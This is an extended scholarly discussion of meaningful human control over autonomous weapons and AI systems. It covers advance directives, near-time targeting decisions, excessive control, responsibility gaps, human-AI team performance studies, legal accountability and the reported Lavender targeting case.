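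These examples show that some delay between the last human decision and its effect is acceptable, but not how much. A grenade goes off within seconds, while a mine can lie in the ground for years. Wood accepts that precautions will probably have to become more extensive as the delay and the distance grow, but he doesn't say when even extensive precautions would stop being enough.

### Permission written in advance

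Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" to authorise an autonomous system's actions during a period when nobody can intervene. These would resemble the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide.

She has in mind systems that act too fast for anyone to follow and systems so slow that nobody could stay alert, such as an underwater vehicle crossing the ocean at a few knots. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones until a person could follow each choice. The directive would then record, among other things, what the system can do, which missions it may carry out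 and in what conditions, how much risk the commander accepts, and who is responsible for which functions.

A signature alone would not make a directive valid. A patient who agrees because her doctors withheld information has not really consented. Similarly, Devitt thinks a commander who received only some of the facts can't be morally responsible for the result.

Devitt suggests some suitable missions, including robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes that disable a ship, but she doesn't write out a directive. For Wood's anti-tank weapon, one might contain terms like these, with purely illustrative numbers:

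- Area: a stretch of heath four kilometres long and two wide, with no farm, road or building site within a kilometre of it.
- Duration: from 02:00 to 03:00 on one night, after which the weapon disarms itself.
- Targets: moving vehicles whose radar profile and engine noise both match those of a tank, up to a maximum of three.
- Condition for launch: scouts have watched the heath since dusk and have seen tanks but no civilians.
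- Responsibility: the commander answers for the choice of area, hour and targets, and the manufacturer for whether the sensors perform as they did in tests.

Even if the weapon's recognition software failed completely, it could hit at most three vehicles on one heath within an hour. The limits on area, duration and number protect people from unforeseen mistakes. An order to destroy enemy tanks anywhere in a province until further notice would also set limits beforehand, but far more could go wrong.

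Devitt herself cites extensive evidence that medical directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and the real choices seldom match the ones the patient imagined. Military plans have the same weakness. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led the British forces to disaster. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it can't change its mind about its instructions. But if directives fail mainly because circumstances change, a machine that follows them exactly is no safer, because it will carry out instructions that are out of date.

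The analogy is also weaker on moral grounds because a commander's directive, unlike a patient's directive about her own body, concerns people who never agreed to it and who bear most of the physical risk.

### A decision close to each attack

Some authors think that planning cannot replace a human decision made close to the time of an attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, O'Connell and Asaro insist that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack, whereas Roorda thinks that NATO's existing procedures for planning an attack and choosing the means are enough. Wood quotes a similar demand from Human Rights Watch for control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation.

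There is a good reason for such demands. Authorising an attack on "tanks on this heath tonight" is a decision about a category, and a person who looks at a particular tank just before the attack may notice a fact that nobody thought to include in the directive.

Wood objects that a strict rule would prohibit defensive systems that armies have used for decades, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, often without a human in or on the loop. His critics could exempt these systems, perhaps because they fire at objects in the air and only when something approaches. But the critics would then be accepting that tight limits can sometimes replace a near-time decision, and the disagreement would be about when those limits are enough.

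A near-time decision can also conflict with another of Asaro's requirements, quoted by Devitt, that the person have enough time to deliberate and be well informed. An operator with one aircraft circling over one suspected target may be able to decide late and still think it through. But if fifty drones reach fifty targets within the same minute, he will have to deliberate early or approve the attacks without deliberating. Devitt adds that people who can't keep up with a fast system may avoid intervening even when things seem to be going badly, because they don't want the blame.

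### When the facts change after launch

Suppose the commander launches the weapon at 02:00 under the directive for the heath. At 02:20 the tank crews surrender by radio and start driving slowly towards her lines with white flags on their turrets. The weapon targets moving vehicles that look and sound like tanks. These are tanks, so a better sensor would not help. She no longer wants to attack them, but she has no way to stop the weapon.

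On Wood's account, the commander still has meaningful control because she understood the weapon, chose sensible limits and knew that things could go wrong. Circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. He seems right that she isn't to blame. It is harder to accept that the weapon still extends her will, since it is carrying out what she wanted at 02:00 against what she wants at 02:20. In terms of the tracking condition, the commander and her weapon together can no longer respond to a new and very important reason. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's remark about the leader without a shut-down button fits this case better, because she may be responsible for the launch but no longer controls the weapon.

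A decision made just before the attack might save the crews. An operator with clear video and half a minute to study it would see the flags and call off the attack. But if his screen shows only the symbol for a tank and a button marked "approve", he will probably press it. He would then be deciding with no more information than the commander had when she signed the directive. A late decision improves control only if the person learns something new and has time to act on it.

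The commander could also have reduced the risk without an operator, by allowing the weapon ten minutes instead of an hour. The crews might still have surrendered in that time, but it would have been less likely. This suggests that how much control limits set beforehand can provide depends on how likely the relevant facts are to change before the machine stops, and on how much harm the machine could do if they did. Wood's argument therefore works for a short mission on an empty heath, but it works badly for a weapon that circles over a town for three days, because too much will change there for anyone to foresee. In that case, the advocates of near-time decisions are right to want someone watching who can intervene.

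### Machines that go on learning

Limits set beforehand also depend on the machine staying the same. Wood's argument excludes systems that learn in the field, and he thinks that probably nobody should deploy them at all. This leaves software that learned during development and doesn't change afterwards, which people can at least test before using.

Tests don't cover everything, however. Devitt imagines a military vehicle whose sensor reports with 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, not the probability that a truck is there. The object might be a cardboard decoy, or fog might make the software mistake every vehicle for a truck. Wood compares unpredictable AI to a fragmentation weapon, whose users control it without knowing where each fragment will land. But a grenade's fragments scatter around one explosion,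 whereas software that misidentifies vehicles in fog may repeat the error all night, wherever it goes.

If a weapon does learn during its mission, some limits will hold better than others. A weapon carrying three warheads can't fire a fourth, and a timer will still disarm it at 03:00 if the learning software can't alter the timer. The limit on target type is much weaker, because the weapon's own software determines what counts as a tank. If that software changes at 02:30 so that it also counts tractors as tanks, the commander's directive to attack only tanks will no longer protect the farmers, even though its wording hasn't changed.

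Wood says that people control even unpredictable systems, and that unpredictability is more a sign that a weapon may not distinguish properly between soldiers and civilians. This is hard to reconcile with his own requirement that users can reasonably foresee what a system will do. If a system is unpredictable enough, that requirement implies that its users lose control over what it does within the limits set for it. They may still control where and for how long it operates, which may be enough for a robot searching an empty mine but not for a weapon near a village.

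### More intervention, less control

If delegation can preserve control, one can't measure control by counting how often people intervene. Suppose a navy required an officer to approve every shot fired by a ship's missile defense system. Some missiles would arrive before he had approved a shot, so the crew would stop fewer of the missiles they wanted to stop. Similarly, a department that replaced its automatic lights with switches would spend more effort on lighting and probably waste more electricity.

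A stop button would have let the commander save the surrendering crews, but it needs a radio link, which the enemy might jam or use to take over the weapon. The button is worth having if, on a given mission, being unable to stop the weapon is more dangerous than having that link. It is probably worth having on a weapon that stays in the air for days, since the commander is likely to learn something she needs to act on, but probably not on a missile that flies for ten seconds.

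In the examples of the ship and the lights, people do too much controlling and have less control as a result. These examples don't show that anyone can have too much control. To show that, an example would need somebody who is fully able to get what they want from a machine, and someone who is worse off because of it.

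## What it could mean to have too much control

In the abstract of an earlier version of his handbook chapter, *Too Much Control* (2022), Di Nucci argues that recent work on control and technology has overlooked the possibility of too much control. He claims that too much control can be a problem for de-escalation in war, and that in healthcare it can shift blame and guilt onto patients. The title of that version ends with "(and Sex?)", but he makes no claim about sex in the abstract.

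Di Nucci's thesis is modest because one convincing case is enough to show that control can be excessive. It could be true even if people have too little control over most AI systems.

### Whether "meaningful" already means the right amount

Someone might object that there can't be too much meaningful control, because "meaningful" already means the right amount and any control beyond that isn't meaningful. The handbook gives this objection some support, since Abbink and colleagues say that "meaningful" is meant to refer to the control people ought to have.

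If "meaningful" control means the right amount of control, there can't be too much of it by definition, but people still need to know how much is right. The usual definitions of meaningful human control don't help with that. Article 36 listed minimum requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed necessary conditions. Both describe a threshold that people have to reach, but control can keep increasing beyond it.

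The morphine pump that adjusts a patient's dose overnight, with a good sensor and a nurse who knows how it can fail, is under meaningful human control. If the hospital wanted more control, it could make the nurse confirm every change of dose. She could still prevent the pump's errors, probably better than before, and she would still answer for what it does. But if the patient woke in pain at three in the morning while she was with somebody else, he would have to wait twenty minutes for her to confirm a higher dose. The hospital's control over the pump would still be above the threshold, but it would be too much control for the patient's good.

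An excess of control is an increase in control that makes things worse for someone, all else being equal. "All else being equal" excludes cases in which only the means of control does the damage, such as a radio link that lets an enemy take over a weapon. The definition is easy to meet because it counts a loss to anyone. A good lock, for example, makes things worse for burglars. An argument against an excess of control therefore also has to consider who loses by it, whether that person has a fair complaint, and what others gain.

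### Five kinds of excess

Control can be excessive for quite different reasons. The following division is this text's own and doesn't come from Di Nucci.

- The person's intervention makes the result worse. A driver grabs the wheel from a car that was already braking correctly, and steers it into a wall.
- Control brings blame that is undeserved or harmful. A nursery gives parents a live camera feed, and when a child falls off a climbing frame, relatives ask his mother why she wasn't watching.
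- Control removes an uncertainty that was useful. A manager used to put an employee's late arrivals down to the buses and let them pass. Once her work phone shows him exactly where she was, he feels he has to do something about it.
- Control destroys the good it aims at. A man who wants his friends to remember his birthday sets reminders on their phones. The messages arrive, but they no longer show that anybody remembered.
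- Control over a thing becomes power over another person. A husband has the only app that opens the front door, so he decides when his wife goes out.

Separating them matters because they need different remedies. The driver should perhaps have less power over the car, or more training. The mother could keep her camera feed if her relatives stopped blaming her. A better reminder would not help the man with the birthday.

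Di Nucci's claim about patients concerns blame. One way control could hinder de-escalation is by removing a useful uncertainty. Trying to control something that has value only when given freely matters most in love and sex. Harmful intervention can happen in any field, and researchers have measured it in hundreds of experiments.

### When people make a machine's results worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well a task was done by people alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. This gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

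People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, it would have been better to leave the task entirely to whichever was better at it, at least on the measures the experimenters used.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better than the people, adding the people lowered its performance by 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample shows both results, using different tasks but the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent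 of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent again, and the two together 90 per cent.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and her colleagues studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. They suspect that the better people are at a task, the better they are at judging when to overrule the machine. The experiments did not test this directly, but it fits the results. Compared with the AI alone, people who could overrule it got four fewer answers right in every hundred on the hotel reviews and seventeen more on the birds.

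Most of those systems were older kinds of AI, so results might differ for newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. They found the same pattern: people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

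In the newer sample, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better than other teams on both comparisons. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division beforehand, too few to show anything. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, though they had made no significant difference in the earlier sample. Vaccaro and colleagues present these findings as leads for further experiments, since teams that divided their work may also have differed in other ways.

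There is also reason for caution about the whole update, because AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI from a different company rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These are small checks, but it helps that the main result agrees with one people compiled by hand.

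A field experiment suggests why dividing the work might help. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) found that advertisements made by teams of people working with AI did about as well with the public as those made by teams of people only. A single figure for the whole advertisement would have hidden that the AI improved the text and made the images slightly worse. Given this difference, an advertiser could leave more of the text to the AI and keep control of the images.

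This evidence counts against giving people the last word merely because they are people. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, and supporters of meaningful human control also care about rare disasters. A reviewer who makes four more small mistakes in a hundred might still be the only one to notice that a target is a school bus. Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and in that comparison AI helped. Their baseline is also a little too strict. When two scores are close, chance helps decide which looks better in a given experiment, so the better score tends to overstate how well that person or machine would do next time.

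### One person's control, another person's crash

It is debatable whether the people who checked hotel reviews had too much control, because, like the naval officer who has to approve every shot, they intervened more but got less of what they wanted.

Nyholm (2022) offers a way to settle this in *A new control problem?*, where he thinks of control as having several dimensions: whether a thing does what someone wants, how well they understand it, and whether they can monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. A person can have a lot of one and little of another, and different people can hold different parts. Control is also more robust the more circumstances it survives, as when a skilled driver keeps control of a car in snow as well as in sunshine. On this view, the people in the hotel experiment had too much of only one dimension, the power to intervene. This matters because a demand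 for more human control is often a demand for more intervention, such as a separate human decision before every attack.

Another of his examples, which he takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, doesn't depend on such distinctions. A self-driving car immediately obeys every spoken order. A passenger tells it to stop on a highway, so it stops in the middle of the traffic and causes a major crash. If he didn't want a crash, one could say that he lacked control over what he really cared about. But if he only wanted to get out and didn't care about anyone else, he was fully in control of his car, and the drivers behind him were worse off because of it.

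### When control is good or bad in itself

People who worry about losing control of AI usually value control as a means to safety. Nyholm agrees that this is the right way to value control over a mere tool. But he thinks some control is good as an end and some is bad in itself, depending on "who is controlling whom or what".

Nyholm's main example of control that is good in itself is self-control. The Stoics counted it as part of virtue, and Kant as part of a person's inner worth, but only when combined with a good will. People also admire a gymnast's control of her body or a violinist's of her instrument, and not just because it leads to medals and concerts. By contrast, being under another person's control is bad in itself for an adult, so a slave owner wrongs his slave even if he gives only sensible orders. Nyholm makes exceptions for children and animals, which others may sometimes control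 for their own good. He adds that even good control calls for moderation, since a person can want so much of it that they become a "control freak".

He then applies this to AI. If an AI system pursues its user's goals, it can be seen as an extension of the user's agency, and controlling it as a form of self-control. The same might be true of organisations. A military unit that keeps control of its AI would then show a kind of virtue, and one that loses control of it would resemble a man who drinks too much and then loses control of his car.

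Controlling a robot that looks and behaves like a person raises a different problem, because it could symbolise one person's complete control over another. Nyholm finds that symbolism distasteful at least, though he doesn't think the control would wrong the robot, since he doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours. But losing control of such a robot might be dangerous, so its owner would have reasons both for and against controlling it. He advises against building humanlike robots without a very good reason. He sees none for giving a human shape to the Tesla Bot, which Elon Musk announced in 2021 as weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from.

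The symbolic argument seems the weaker of the two. A puppeteer has complete control over a human-shaped figure, and nobody minds. Perhaps people would mind if the puppet begged to be let go and the puppeteer laughed, but they would then be objecting to what he was acting out rather than to total control alone.

The argument about self-control has a problem that matters more for machines already in use. On Nyholm's account, a police force that tightly controls its own surveillance software is exercising self-control. But if it uses the software to decide whom to stop and search, that control also gives it power over the people on the street. The control is then both good in itself, as self-control, and bad, as control over other people. The people on the street would be no freer if the police gave up control of the software, so they need some control over the police instead.

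Nyholm also wrote the handbook's second chapter. According to Abbink and colleagues, there he discusses the nature of control more broadly and expands a leading theory of meaningful human control.

### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps, which most writers on AI treat as defects to repair, are welcome because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. In a tragic choice, moral obligations conflict, and the one left unmet still binds the person choosing. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two dying patients, one aged 80 and one aged 50, lets down the other whichever she saves.

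Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both. Another is that the right choice is simply the rescue that would add more years of healthy life. Danaher answers with the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts are like conflicts between wishes, not beliefs. A man who believes he married on a Friday gives up that belief when the certificate shows a Saturday, but a man who wants to spend the same summer in Aruba and in New York doesn't stop wanting New York when he books Aruba. A critic could reply that the doctor's regret is only a feeling and doesn't prove that she broke a duty. That wouldn't defeat Danaher's argument, which depends only on such choices seeming tragic to the people who have to make them.

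He thinks people cope with the conflict in three ways. They deny it, which rewards ignorance. They decide and live with their choice, which brings guilt, and often blame from others who would have chosen differently. Or they pass the choice to somebody else, who suffers instead. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatising material so that users don't have to.

A machine feels no distress, so handing it a tragic choice could remove the burden rather than shift it to someone else. But this works only if nobody later holds the person who delegated the choice responsible, since that would return the burden to her, so Danaher wants to leave the responsibility gap open. He restricts the argument to choices that really are tragic and to reliable systems that deal with the moral trade-offs, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the habit of moral judgment.

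One objection is that a coin would do just as well. Danaher agrees that a lottery suits cases where the claims are equal, but a health service that has to divide its budget among many treatments needs a way to weigh them.

Di Nucci raises a deeper objection in his book on the control paradox. In Danaher's version of the example, the managers of a hospital let a machine distribute the money. If they had distributed it themselves, they would have been responsible for the result, and Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing a machine to do it should make them any less responsible.

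Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the later choice isn't. Two farmers who quarrel over a field act well if they take the dispute to an arbitrator, and they don't have to defend how he divides the field. This supports delegation but not a responsibility gap, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator for his reasons and hold him to account if he took a bribe. Danaher also says Di Nucci assumes the managers would have deserved blame for making the choice themselves. Danaher thinks they often wouldn't have if the choice was tragic. That is a good answer, but it makes the machine less necessary, because the managers could make the choice themselves and the rest of us could stop blaming them. Danaher hopes machines will help break the habit of blame, so he treats them partly as a remedy for other people's unfairness.

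A third worry is that organisations will call a choice tragic to escape responsibility for it. After advertisers used Facebook's automated categories to target antisemites, the company promised to change but pointed to the complexity of its algorithms. Danaher wants open discussion of whether a choice is tragic before anyone delegates it, and insurance funds to compensate people who are harmed. The discussion would have to include people outside the organisation, since its managers have an interest in finding their choices tragic. In a largely admiring review in Jotwell, a legal scholar who had called for closing accountability gaps in autonomous weapons notes that Danaher is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability.

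The last objection is that software can make tragic choices harder to ignore. Some American courts used a program to score how likely defendants were to reoffend, and journalists found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that several reasonable standards of fairness can't all be met together. A programmer has to choose between those standards, while a judge can leave the conflict vague in her own mind. Danaher replies that designers could build systems that don't reveal how they weigh competing considerations, and that this may be an advantage in tragic cases.

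This answer is hard to reconcile with his own condition that people should delegate only to a system they trust to handle the trade-offs. The hospital managers can't trust an opaque system to do so without looking at its results. If they find that it regularly gives less to the old and leave it switched on, they do so knowingly and again bear the burden of the choice.

Danaher's argument is strongest when it is about blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute over responsibility gaps to an older one about how much attitudes such as resentment matter to responsibility. Someone who thinks these attitudes matter little will find it easy to give up blame. But the family of the 80-year-old may want an explanation without wanting to blame anyone. A doctor who made the choice could tell them why she saved the other patient and admit that their father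 had a claim too. If she left the choice to an opaque machine, she would feel less guilt, but nobody could explain the decision to the family.

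## War: what control of weapons and targeting requires

Danaher would leave a responsibility gap open only when a choice is tragic and a reliable machine makes it. Suppose a weapon destroys a school because its software mistook the school for a barracks. This case meets neither condition, because the machine wasn't reliable and nobody faced a tragic choice. The parents would want to know why no one stopped the attack and who will be held responsible for it.

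International humanitarian law, the rules for the conduct of war, requires anyone who plans an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. These duties also apply to attacks with autonomous weapons, but states and scholars dispute how much human control is needed to fulfil them.

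Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start from the main objections to autonomous weapons and ask what a person would have to do to meet each one. They arrive at three functions:

- As a "fail-safe actor", the person keeps a malfunction from ending in an attack on civilians or in excessive harm to them.
- As an "accountability attractor", the person is in a position where a court could hold them criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
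- As a "moral agency enactor", the person makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

The case for a human fail-safe is that machines make mistakes hardly any soldier would. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, a person might still catch some of them. That isn't certain, since in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people who could overrule a better-performing machine usually made its average results worse.

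Moral agency would matter even if a weapon never made a mistake, because it concerns lawful targets as well. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to perform all three functions every time. A timer that disarms a stray missile, for example, prevents harm but cannot be held legally responsible.

### Five levels of control

Many proposals apply one rule to every weapon. The Dutch government, for instance, held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for targets that planners know and can map beforehand, but not for a weapon that searches for its own targets. At the other extreme, a rule against any autonomy would ban systems that hardly anyone objects to, such as the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells and missiles.

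They therefore propose a "differentiated" approach, in which the control required varies with the weapon and its use. They adapt its five levels of control from work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
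| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that planners chose beforehand; people or crewed objects in places without civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person watching can stop it | Defence against objects only |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless the area and time are so small that a person has in effect chosen the target |

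Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call "bridge rules" and write as if-then statements. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. Nearby civilians are a reason for more control, and so is a weapon's ability to learn, fly in a swarm or wait in the air for a target. One of their examples is roughly that if a system only defends against objects, in orderly enough surroundings, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it.

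The words "against objects" matter because some defensive systems, such as a robot sentry on the Korean border, fire at people. In a shorter version, *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini had allowed level 4 for purely defensive systems in general. In both versions, though, they want a person to approve each of the sentry's targets, partly to check whether someone is surrendering or wounded.

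The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one of its modes, an operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile searches it and selects which target to hit. The operator must be fairly sure that the box contains a target, because the missile can't wait in the air and would otherwise be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode. They point out that an early Brimstone that had only this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target with a laser. This shows that a military user had doubts about even this limited autonomy, but not that the first version was illegal, since rules of engagement can be stricter than the law.

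The default has the advantage of covering weapons that diplomats did not foresee, because a person has to choose a new weapon's targets until states agree on an exception. The International Committee of the Red Cross instead wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under its proposal, a new, predictable weapon that targets unoccupied vehicles would be legal from the start, within those restrictions.

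But the default could also make a treaty harder to reach. If every exception needs general agreement, one state could block an exception for another's missile defences. Naval powers would probably refuse to join unless the treaty already contained exceptions for the systems they rely on.

### A ship and a town

A warship has a gun that detects and shoots down missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. If a missile approaches at 300 metres per second and the ship's radar first detects it 15 kilometres away, the crew has 50 seconds before it hits. If four missiles arrive together and an officer has to approve each shot, she has about 12 seconds per missile, and less in practice because the gun needs time to fire.

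Compare this with a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours and needs no operator once activated. Suppose a commander launches one against an air-defence radar in a field outside a town. In the third hour, the radar's crew moves it next to a hospital and switches it on again.

The ship's officer has to know what the gun will identify as a missile and which friendly or civilian aircraft might come within range. She can learn most of this before she switches the gun to automatic, and her radar shows her if the situation changes. The munition's commander knew at launch that the radar was in an empty field, but by the third hour that knowledge is no longer useful. Somebody has to know where the radar is now, who is near it and how far the blast would reach, but the munition's sensor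 detects only that a radar is transmitting.

Their decisions differ too. The officer decides when to use automatic fire and in which directions. She doesn't have to weigh civilian lives for each missile, because shooting one down on the open sea seldom endangers anyone else. In a busy harbour it might, and she would need to reconsider. When the radar is beside a hospital, someone has to judge whether the expected harm to the patients is excessive. A ban on attacks within 500 metres of a hospital would help in this case, but it wouldn't help if the crew parked the radar beside a wedding. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore have a person choose the target.

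Both of them also need a way to stop the weapon, but the default when nobody acts should differ. The ship's gun should fire unless the officer vetoes it, because waiting for approval may let the missile kill the crew. The munition over the town should attack only with someone's approval, so it should hold off if nobody responds or the radio link fails. Leaving the radar intact for another day is a smaller loss than destroying a hospital.

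A definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, brings out the same contrast. A commander has control over an outcome if

1. there is an order she can give, such that
2. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The order to switch on the ship's gun comes close to passing this test for the outcome "the gun fires at incoming missiles". The order to launch the munition fails it for the outcome "the radar is destroyed and no patient is hurt", because that depends on where the radar's crew goes. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a commander can claim control only if she has good reason to think the battlefield still resembles her picture of it, and she loses that reason over nine hours in a town.

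The philosopher Miller (2025) is more permissive about attacks on people. He would ban weapons that nobody can stop once they are running, but under strict conditions he accepts some lethal weapons that a person only supervises. A short-range drone with a small explosive charge, used over trenches that civilians left long ago, may be a suitable case. He also considers the stakes, for example when a country like Ukraine is fighting for its existence. But if the supervisor can only veto the drone's attacks and looks away for three seconds, it may kill a man with his hands up. A drone that needs approval would not fire until the supervisor gave it. Miller's conditions therefore probably reduce the danger to civilians but don't protect soldiers who surrender.

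### What a court would have to prove

Suppose the munition does hit the hospital. The commander may truthfully say that she didn't know the radar had moved, the programmers that they never chose a target, and the manufacturer that nobody could have tested the weapon in every possible situation.

To convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to show intent or knowledge as well as the act. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that when an autonomous weapon carries out an attack that would have been a crime if a soldier had done it, there may be nobody who had the required intent or knowledge. The state that used the weapon could still pay compensation, but they don't accept this as a substitute for criminal trials, which serve to condemn and punish individuals. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal's remark that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities".

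Miller doubts there is a gap in moral responsibility here. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway, they are to blame for what it did, and the designers and operators who knew share the blame. That seems right, but "should have known" describes negligence, and a court usually needs more than negligence to convict someone of a war crime.

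Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to close the legal gap. Kwik collected what states, organisations and scholars had demanded under the name of meaningful human control between 2013 and 2021, and arranged their demands in the order in which a commander would meet them:

1. Awareness: the commander understands the weapon, the place where it will operate and how each will affect the other, including what the enemy may do to disrupt the weapon.
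2. Weaponeering, a military term for choosing the means of attack: she decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. Context control: she limits its targets, ammunition, area and time, and may keep a live link to it.
4. Predictability: she can foresee roughly what it will do, because she understands it and has limited it.
5. Accountability: she can fairly answer for the outcome, as a result of everything before.

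The elements can partly make up for one another. For example, a commander who struggles to understand a weapon's software can confine the weapon to a smaller area for a shorter time. The live link is the exception. Kwik found real opposition to the idea that the law requires a live link, but also found others who insisted that it does, and left the question open.

In the hospital case, a prosecutor could use this list to ask what the commander knew. Suppose she knew that such radars move often, that there was a hospital nearby and that the munition could not recognise it. She still let the munition search for nine hours. Kwik would say that her choice of weapon and her failure to limit it caused the attack, and that she can't plead ignorance.

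This answers the programmers' and manufacturer's question of who caused the harm, but it doesn't fully answer the question about the commander's state of mind. She knew that the munition might hit the hospital, but she didn't intend it to or know that it would. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, has examined whether the war crime of attacking civilians can cover a commander who takes such a risk. If recklessness is enough, Kwik's list gives a court most of what it needs to convict her. If it isn't, the list may help to prove that she was reckless, but she still couldn't be convicted, and states would have to change the criminal law as well as the weapon.

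Kwik's elements are probably easier for a military lawyer to use than Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels because they follow the steps armies already take when planning attacks. But Kwik leaves it to later work to determine how much of each element the law requires, so a commander could satisfy the elements with a twenty-minute limit or perhaps a two-hour one. The levels are cruder, but they specify who has to choose the target.

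### Approving targets one by one

At level 3, the weapon does not attack until a person approves the target. Whether this puts people in control depends on what the person can do before approving, although armies often cite the approval itself as proof of control.

If a program proposes 200 targets a day to one analyst who works eight hours without a break, he has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. In that time he can check that an address exists. He can't find out why the program classified the man who lives there as a fighter, so he will probably approve the attack even if the classification is wrong. His control is nominal because he has the formal power to stop an attack but not the time or knowledge to use it well.

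Giving people more time may not be enough. Kwik lists three reasons why people who supervise a weapon may have no real control: they don't understand the system, they don't know the situation on the ground, or they trust the machine too much. The last is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that this bias gets worse when a person's only job is to override decisions a machine has already made.

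The best-known case is Israel's use of the AI system Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army used it knowing that about one marking in ten was wrong. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

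The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must examine every target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the check was badly matched to the error. Confirming that the target is a man would reveal that a woman is using a marked man's phone, but not that the man is a rescue worker or has the same name as a fighter. If the army's account is right, the analysts could correct the database, but only if they had other sources and enough time to consult them. The army's rule that they must examine each target doesn't show how they did so on a busy night.

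Better checking would also have prevented only some of the harm. Miller thinks the Israeli army seems to have applied an extremely permissive reading of proportionality, which allowed it to put tens of civilians at extreme risk to kill one militant. An analyst who correctly identifies a militant and approves the strike under such a rule is in control of the weapon. The civilians die because of the rule, and those who set it should be held responsible.

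In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, intended to turn intelligence into options for commanders more quickly. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If the agents produce three times as many options and the staff stays the same, each option gets a third of the attention. An army could test whether its officers still use their judgment by putting false targets into a training exercise and counting how many they reject.

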